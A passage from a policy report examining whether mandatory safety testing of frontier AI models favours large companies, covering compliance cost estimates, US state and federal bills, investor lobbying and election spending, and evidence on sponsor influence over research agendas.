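| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $20 million | 10% | Nothing |

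The duty to test could ruin the smallest company unless it is exempt. If there is an exemption, the smallest company that still has to pay loses 0.4 percent of its revenue. That is a hundred times the largest company's share, but it is unlikely to put the smaller company out of business. The exempt start-up gets a slight cost advantage over its biggest competitors.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier models, resemble the version with the exemption. Both impose legal duties when the computation used to train a model exceeds a threshold. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the threshold is the same in both laws, and both define a "large" developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The heavier duties apply only to large developers. New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according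 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The exemption creates a new problem, because it gives companies a reason to keep their revenue just below the threshold. In the example, a company that goes just over $500 million owes $2 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $10 million in revenue to make up the loss. Few AI companies would hold back their growth to avoid this, because a company whose revenue doubles every year gets from $500 million to $510 million in about ten days.

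A more serious problem is that a company's revenue does not reliably show how dangerous its models are. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a dangerous model before it has sold anything. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation. Raising the revenue threshold would exempt more companies, but it would also leave more models untested.

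The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the most advanced models by compute and does not exempt companies with low revenue. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost at tens of millions of euros, so a well-funded start-up with $20 million in revenue could have to comply. The Commission says the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice concerns only a small number of companies, but a fixed compute threshold will cover poorer companies as computing gets cheaper.

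SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Musk supported, dealt with this by covering only models that had also cost more than $100 million to train. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends duties that are proportionate to the risk and that companies have the resources to meet. It describes the use of thresholds in AI policy as still at an early stage.

### Estimates of compliance costs

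The most detailed estimate for Europe is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. It estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which The Future Society considered the strictest proposal under discussion. It assumes that a developer would need five extra employees for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system. The third column of the table gives the total cost.

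| Operations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1.99 billion | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Between the smallest and largest models, investment rises about 33-fold and the compliance cost only 1.7-fold. That supports the claim that testing costs are mostly fixed. But even for the smallest model in the table, an extra cost of 1.34 percent seems very unlikely to stop somebody from building it.

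The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and some of its choices make compliance look like a small share of development costs. It counted the full price of buying chips, whereas a small company may rent them. If a developer spent €50 million on training a 10^25 FLOP model, the same compliance cost would be about 2 percent of that spending instead of 0.42 percent. The estimate also leaves out product delays and predates the final code of practice by more than a year.

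Opponents of regulation sometimes quote much higher figures. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the AI Act could make up as much as 17 percent of an AI system's cost, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17 percent figure dates from 2021, when the proposed act had no special rules for general-purpose models, so it is a poor guide to what a frontier developer pays under the code.

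Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to report to it every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) cites the department's estimate that this would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15 companies, the most it expected. Industry groups said the estimate was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. These figures cover reporting but not necessarily the tests themselves.

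Official estimates of this kind are often inaccurate. Rinehart notes that the GAO checked 200 of them in 2018 and found one as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) gives several chatbots' estimates of the time needed to comply with New York's law, which range from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $100 an hour, roughly the lawyers' wage in Rinehart's earlier article, the highest estimate comes to $281,000, or 0.06 percent of the revenue of the smallest developer that counts as "large". These figures are rough, because the chatbots had no company's accounts to work from and New York has since amended the law. But Rinehart opposed the bill, and even his highest figure is far below the hypothetical $2 million.

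### What it costs to test a model now

Running a dangerous-capability evaluation is often the cheapest part of it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With its cyber safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At the median price, all 12 runs of the newer model would cost about $2,000, which almost any start-up could afford.

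Building the test cost much more than running it. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. If five specialists had worked on it full-time at $300,000 a year each, their pay alone would have been $625,000, about 300 times the cost of the 12 runs. The AI Safety Fund's grants, which averaged at least $450,000 per project, suggest a similar scale.

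Test builders also have to keep replacing their tests, because once a model succeeds every time, the test cannot show whether the next model is more dangerous. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last "a lot longer". If every company had to build its own tests, replacing them would be a heavy recurring cost for a small company. A government paid for Zero Energy, and it can use the same network to test models from many companies.

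Testing whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory is slow and expensive because researchers have to recruit, train and supervise human participants. If 100 participants each worked for 200 hours at $30 an hour, their wages would cost $600,000, before equipment and biosafety staff. Cheaper computing would hardly reduce that cost, so a law that required every developer to run such a trial would burden small companies far more than a law that required automated tests.

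Delay may cost a small company more than either kind of test. A start-up that spends $5 million a month and has nothing else to sell loses $15 million if a test holds up its model for three months, while a large company can keep selling its older models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed or prevented releases, though data protection rules seemed to have done so. But its data ended before August 2026, when regulators gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

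AI should make some of the work of complying with testing rules cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI agents will be able to run safety tests, write the required reports and deal with regulators. It proposes that lawmakers delay a requirement until AI can do most of the work, which would help small companies in particular. Automation wouldn't help with mandatory waiting periods or tests that require people.

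### How testing costs compare with training costs

Supporters of testing rules reply that anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can afford to test it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. Required tests costing $2 million would equal 0.2 percent of a $1 billion run, so the price of chips keeps out many more competitors than testing does.

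The reply is weaker for companies that follow the leaders. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models, and much of the rest paid for experiments. A competitor that can see which ideas worked may skip many of those experiments and build a similar model for a fraction of the price. If it needed only $50 million, the testing duty would add 4 percent to its costs. Investors who had already put in $50 million would probably still pay that.

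### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The estimates so far cover costs, not how companies and their customers respond. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which came into force in May 2018, provides some evidence of such responses. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) studies the outside suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. Its published version follows more than 27,000 leading websites before and after the law took effect.

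In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of suppliers fell by 15 percent for visitors in the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained market share. The drop in use and the rise in concentration both faded overall by the end of 2018, but Johnson and colleagues found that they lasted among advertising suppliers, the group regulators watched most closely.

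*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper that found a larger effect on phone apps. According to that paper, GDPR caused about a third of the apps on Google's Play store to disappear and reduced the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third.

These results don't apply directly to AI testing. GDPR applied to small businesses as well as large ones, whereas the American state laws exempt small developers from their main duties. A modest legal bill can also wipe out the profit on a simple app, which costs far less to make than a frontier model.

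The websites' behaviour is more relevant. They may have kept Google partly because a large supplier seemed legally safer, though Johnson and colleagues also mention that large suppliers may have had better products. Hospitals and banks could behave similarly when choosing an AI model. If large developers publish safety tests because the law requires it, cautious customers may avoid an exempt start-up that has none. The exemption would save the start-up money but wouldn't win back those customers, so the start-up might have to pay for the tests anyway.

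### Who writes the standards and who pays for the tests

Large AI companies help to write the rules. Nearly 1,000 participants took part in drafting the EU code, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They included academics, safety experts and civil society groups as well as developers. But IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, recommended the finished code to AI companies as "aligned with their needs".

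CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the strictest American state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Such a law costs large companies almost nothing extra, because they already do what it requires. A newcomer has to set up the same procedures from scratch, although it can copy much of the paperwork from its competitors' published safety frameworks.

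The content of the laws suggests that large companies have used their influence mainly to keep the rules light. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits by independent assessors, but its successor, SB 53, does not, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A company trying to exclude small rivals would have wanted to keep the audits because they are a large fixed cost. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law fits the same pattern. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that it specified preemption, the overriding of state laws, in much more detail than how anyone would measure risks or who would assess them. Stigler's theory that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit fits these cases fairly well, but the benefit seems to have been lower costs for every company the laws cover.

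When shareholders fund testing research, they probably help small companies too. A start-up can use SecureBio's virology test, which the AI Safety Fund supported, without hiring virologists to write its own. The AI Security Institute says it also gives away software that evaluators can use to determine when they have run a test enough times. Good tests may also make lawmakers more likely to require testing, since they can hardly require tests that don't exist. But a company required to test would spend much less running a shared test than inventing its own.

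### Open-weight models

The entrenchment argument is much stronger for open-weight models. If a company with a closed model discovers a danger after release, it can add a filter, retrain the model or take it offline. An open-weight developer cannot do any of this to copies that people have already downloaded, even if a regulator orders a recall. The AI Act has allowed such orders since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

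Open-weight developers therefore have to find problems before release. Their tests also need to be more thorough, because anyone can train a downloaded model further to remove its safeguards, and evaluators have to measure what the model could do after such an attempt. A bad result is also more expensive for these developers, and a rule that only delays a closed model could stop an open-weight model from being released at all. If a closed model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, its maker can add a filter and still sell it. An open-weight developer may have to remove the ability itself, for instance by training a new model on different data, or give up the release.

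This extra burden reflects a real difference in risk, so it does not show that a rule is biased. But it would fall on some of the closed companies' strongest competitors on price. In AISI's tests, one long attempt to break into a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. On one such network, open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed ones.

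At present, the leading closed companies can charge for an ability for some months before customers can get something similar almost free. A ban on releasing open-weight models above a certain level of hacking ability would extend that period indefinitely. That could be worth far more to Anthropic's shareholders than the difference in testing costs. The ban would also hurt some large companies, since Meta and Alibaba have released open-weight models.

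The safety case for such a ban is serious. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-secured network for $168 when its safeguards are off, and anyone could switch off the safeguards on an open-weight model with the same ability. The AI Security Institute warns that the earlier gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability. If they do, governments will have to accept either the danger or a loss of competition, and better tests can measure only the danger.

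European law restricts open-weight developers less than a ban would. According to interface, a European policy institute, the code's transparency chapter does not apply to models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. Above the compute threshold, though, developers of open-weight models have the same safety duties as developers of closed models.

### Which designs entrench large companies

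Testing rules would be most likely to entrench large companies if they took the form of licensing that required each model to pass an outside test before release. Few evaluators have the skills to run these tests, and a government institute with limited staff would naturally test the most capable models first. A small company that could afford a test might still wait months for someone to run it. A deadline for the evaluator would help. If the evaluator missed it, the company could release a closed model while the test continued, but releasing open weights before the test was finished would be too risky.

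Rules that prescribe testing methods can also favour established companies. A requirement to run a trial with human participants, or to copy a large company's internal procedures, imposes a fixed cost even where a cheaper test would be enough. Lawmakers can instead specify what a developer must find out and accept any sound method.

Flat penalties, like flat costs, weigh more heavily on smaller companies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion. The fines therefore deter the largest companies least. Setting the maximum fine as a percentage of revenue would correct this.

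Reporting laws that combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, as California's and New York's do, probably do little to entrench large companies. Lawmakers could phase in the duties between, say, $500 million and $1 billion in revenue instead of imposing them all at $500 million. To avoid missing a dangerous model from a small company, they could also require a cheap automated test of every model above the compute threshold and reserve expensive trials for models that score worryingly high.

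Governments could build the tests themselves and charge developers in proportion to revenue. At a rate of 0.01 percent, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay $5 million a year, and one with $20 million would pay $2,000. Both companies' models could then be given the same tests, and the shareholders of the largest companies would bear most of the cost without choosing what the tests measure.

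## Which investors backed and fought laws on frontier AI testing

In California in 2024, most of the large AI companies and investors who spoke publicly about the strictest state bill on testing opposed it. They were friendlier to later laws, which demanded less. Their opposition to the 2024 bill suggests that testing rules may not protect large AI companies from smaller rivals, since owners who expected that protection would have had a reason to support the bill.

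### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, take reasonable care to prevent this, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

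Wiener weakened the bill that August after the industry objected. He dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and perjury charges for false safety statements, and he narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in July. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

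OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener the same day, arguing that frontier safety was a federal matter and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Google and Meta had sent critical letters in June. Meta objected mainly that the liability would discourage developers from releasing open-weight models. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm, campaigned publicly against the bill. Musk supported it in a post on X. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, also supported it.

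Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that the bill would hurt start-ups. This argument was weak for the bill's direct duties, because few start-ups could have spent $100 million on training a model. It was stronger for start-ups that build products on Meta's open-weight models, because Meta might have stopped releasing them.

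### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Developers of any frontier model must publish a report when they release it, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law doesn't require companies to run or pass any particular test. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement shortly before the final vote.

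Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to federal testing or the EU's code of practice. OpenAI and Meta both welcomed the law once it was signed. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that it made some allowance for start-ups but warned that regulating how companies develop models could entrench the biggest ones. His firm owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, so it would share in any such benefit.

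New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. Alex Bores, a Democratic state assembly member, co-wrote it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. They dropped the ban, adopted the $500 million revenue threshold, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

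A partner at Andreessen Horowitz attacked the June version of New York's bill. Jack Clark of Anthropic also criticized it as too broad and worried that its fines could hurt smaller companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the law that Governor Hochul signed.

### The federal proposals of 2026

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Amodei had publicly opposed the moratorium, but OpenAI and Google had asked the White House that spring for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. After such a lopsided vote, companies that wanted to override state laws had to offer some federal regulation in return.

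On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. It proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the substance of recent and pending state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. That week two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups objected to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

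Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Main duties | Who is covered | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Published safety framework; outside verification every six months for large developers | Models above 10^26 operations, developers with revenue above $50 million | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Draft; the FRONTIER Act replaced its frontier provisions |
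| FRONTIER Act (July) | Yearly audit for large developers; continuing outside assessment for very large ones | Same compute threshold, with higher tiers based on spending and revenue | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | In House committees |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's Senate draft | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks; government may block a release | The most advanced models | Overrides state AI laws | No published text; talks stalled in September |
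| SAFE AI Act (November) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | Frontier models | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Outline only |

The FRONTIER Act would do the most to check the companies' own tests. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a "very large" developer is one that has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Such a developer would have to hire a licensed verifier with access to its unredacted records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. The GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry, which matters if AI investors also own or fund the verifiers.

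The June draft required outside verification for every developer with more than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require it only for the richest few, so companies such as Google and OpenAI would bear the highest costs. The bill is therefore unlikely to protect them from smaller competitors, although they would benefit from no longer having to follow different state rules.

At least one prominent critic of the June draft came to support the revised bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted some changes. The supporters quoted there come from policy groups, and none represents an AI company or an investment firm.

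The bill has three sponsors from each party, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after its referral to committees on 23 July. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

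Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy had a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of these to advance. No federal testing law had passed by early December. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

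### Who took which side

The table lists public positions on the state laws and federal proposals. "None known" means only that no clear public statement is on record. Any of these people may have lobbied in private.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal proposals of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised | Opposed | Its founders fund a group that wants light national rules to override state laws |
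| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought alternatives, then welcomed it | Welcomed the signed version | Proposed its own framework |
| Meta | Opposed | Welcomed it after signing | Opposed the June version through an industry alliance | None known |
| Google | Objected | None known | None known | None known |
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Endorsed | Criticised the June version, welcomed the signed one | Funds a group that wants stronger safeguards |
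| Musk | Supported | None known | None known | None known |
| Tallinn | None known | None known | None known | None known, but wants a moratorium |
| Schmidt | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Reid Hoffman | None known | None known | None known | None known |

Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn and was an early backer of OpenAI. In his book *Superagency* (2025), he favoured releasing AI early and fixing problems as they appear, which suggests that he would dislike mandatory tests before release. Schmidt has rejected a "hands-off" policy. These general views don't establish whether either man would have supported a particular bill. The investor-donors who fund a lot of research on testing have mostly stayed out of the public debate over whether to require it.

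### Leading the Future and Public First

The investors who took sides also spent heavily on elections, mainly through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission.

Leading the Future is a group that wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the venture firm's founders, gave $25 million each, according to filings cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

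Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC on that side (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be used for elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Even with that condition, the money can free up the nonprofit's other funds for campaigns.

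AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't have to name their donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

The filings do not show where all the money went. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. The group had reported only $28.4 million of election spending by mid-October and ended the campaign with just over $20 million, so some of the $100 million announced at its launch may never have arrived.

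Two of the group's main donors had second thoughts. Brockman cancelled a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted giving at all. Hashim and Irwin found that the group reported no new donations between July and September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### How the contests ended

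The most expensive contest was the June primary for a House seat in New York City, where the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The table adds several results from November, most of them from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

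| Contest | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: $13 million to $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
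| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

The figures are ranges because the sources' counts differ. Stan puts Public First's spending for Bores at about $15 million, but the combined total in Sledge leaves about $13 million for Public First.

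Press accounts often combined AI and cryptocurrency money, which made the AI groups' losses look larger. White reported that, as of the morning after the election, the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on one Senate race in Ohio. The AI groups had little money at stake in competitive general-election races, which had received only 5 percent of their direct spending by late October.

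Opposition to AI data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Neither the congressional elections nor these measures were a vote on AI testing. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", a nickname that had more to do with electricity and land than with dangerous-capability evaluations. Leading the Future also made some choices that had little connection with its aims, such as spending $200,000 to support a congressman who co-sponsored an AI kill-switch bill.

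### How well financial interest explains their positions

The fight over SB 1047 is the best evidence against the idea that investors in large companies wanted testing rules to keep out rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta could all have afforded the tests but opposed the bill, perhaps because they expected legal liability and delays to cost them more than they would gain from weaker competition. Andreessen Horowitz owns parts of many start-ups as well as OpenAI, and Conway also invests in start-ups, so they are less useful examples than Brockman, who helps run a single very large company and paid to fight regulation.

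According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. The entrenchment argument predicts that position, but OpenAI later opposed a California bill that carried real penalties.

Its later record suggests that it accepted light rules to avoid strict ones. It opposed SB 1047, asked for a substitute for SB 53, and welcomed SB 53 after its audit requirement was removed. It then proposed a federal law that would impose similar duties and override state laws. Meta's praise for SB 53 and its opposition to the stricter version of the RAISE Act fit the same pattern. A company could also prefer SB 53 because it thought the law was better written. The demand to override state laws is stronger evidence, because it would stop states from adding tests later if the light rules failed.

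Anthropic is harder to classify. Endorsing SB 53 required little sacrifice and suited its reputation for caution. Amodei's $1 million was about 0.005 percent of his fortune. But Anthropic also opposed the moratorium on state laws, even though the moratorium would have spared it from regulation, and it funds a group that wants stricter rules than those Anthropic now has to follow.

Other cases are better examples of people acting against their own financial interest. Hashim and Irwin report that some of the money for AI safety campaigns came from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of them presumably own shares, and ordinary employees get much less public credit for donating than a chief executive does. The moratorium Tallinn has called for would cost him far more than any of these bills. Musk's support for SB 1047, which would probably have covered xAI, is also some evidence of acting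 against his own interest, despite his rivalry with OpenAI.

Support for the SAFE AI Act could distinguish companies that want federal safety rules from those that mainly want to escape state ones. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, propose civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could still pass stricter laws, so a company that supported the bill on those terms would be accepting new federal duties without escaping any state ones.

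## Whether donors' investments show in the risks and tests they fund

No published study appears to compare the grants of donors who own AI shares with those of donors who don't. The closest evidence comes from medicine and nutrition, where companies that pay for research on their own products have affected both the questions scientists study and the results they publish.

### What sponsorship does to drug trials

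For the 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The table gives the main results. A risk ratio of 1 means no difference between the two groups.

| Outcome | Risk ratio for sponsored studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
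|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to support a conclusion.

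The choice of comparison seems a more likely cause of the gap than sloppy methods. Lundh and colleagues found no difference on most standard measures of quality, and the sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of industry-funded trials, most of which tested the sponsor's drug against a placebo, another of its own drugs, or a different dose of the same one. Even when well run, such a trial doesn't show whether a competitor's drug works better.

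AI tests could have the same weakness. An evaluator may accurately measure a model's knowledge of viruses while nobody pays for tests whose results the funder would rather not know.

### How sponsors shape the questions

Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 articles about sponsors' influence on what researchers study. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor, seven used companies' internal documents, and ten used surveys or interviews with researchers. In the 19 comparisons, industry tended to favour research on products and activities that it could sell, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). Food companies, for example, preferred studies of single nutrients, which they can advertise, to studies of whole diets.

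Fabbri's team also examined projects that food companies funded. About 40 percent dealt with lack of exercise and 10 percent with highly processed food. Only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars had published enough detail to analyse, so the figures may not hold for the whole industry.

The sugar industry went further and influenced a government's research programme. In 1966 the US National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme to end tooth decay within a decade. Sugar companies had known since at least 1950 that their product damaged teeth. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, used the industry's own papers to trace what it did next:

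- It helped pay for research on an enzyme to break up dental plaque and on a vaccine against tooth decay.
- In October 1969 its research foundation held a meeting on priorities. Eight of the nine members of the institute's steering committee took part.
- Later that year it sent the institute a report on what to study. Kearns and her colleagues compared this line by line with the institute's 1971 call for research, and found that the call had incorporated 78 percent of it.

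The call left out research that could have hurt the sugar industry, which had particularly feared tests of how much tooth decay different foods cause. No one had to publish a false result for this to happen. A vaccine against tooth decay would have been useful, but it would also have let people keep eating sugar, much as a filter lets an AI company keep selling a model.

Kearns found the papers in 2010, in a chemist's files at the University of Illinois. Without them, the 1971 call would have looked like an ordinary list of scientific priorities. Influence on a research agenda is harder to detect than biased results. Anyone who suspects that a drug trial is biased can compare it with an independent trial of the same drug, but detecting influence on the agenda requires knowing what researchers would have studied with different funding.

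Asking researchers whether donors influenced them may not help. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that people may overlook outside influences on their own choice of topic. It also cites analyses that found no significant skew from commercial research, so sponsorship does not always cause one.

### Company money in AI research

Studies of AI research have mostly traced money from companies, not from their shareholders. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared big technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They examined the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among those who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 19 of 33 (58 percent) had received a grant or award from a big technology company. Including past jobs and student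 fellowships raised the figure to 32 of 33.

Ties were common, but these numbers don't measure whether they changed anyone's research. A single grant at any point in a career counted as a tie, and the funding of another 16 professors was unknown. In the paper's tables, 48 of 83 AI professors of all kinds had direct company funding, again 58 percent, so the companies don't seem to have singled out people who worked on ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies meant to influence universities, but they think the money does so regardless of intent.

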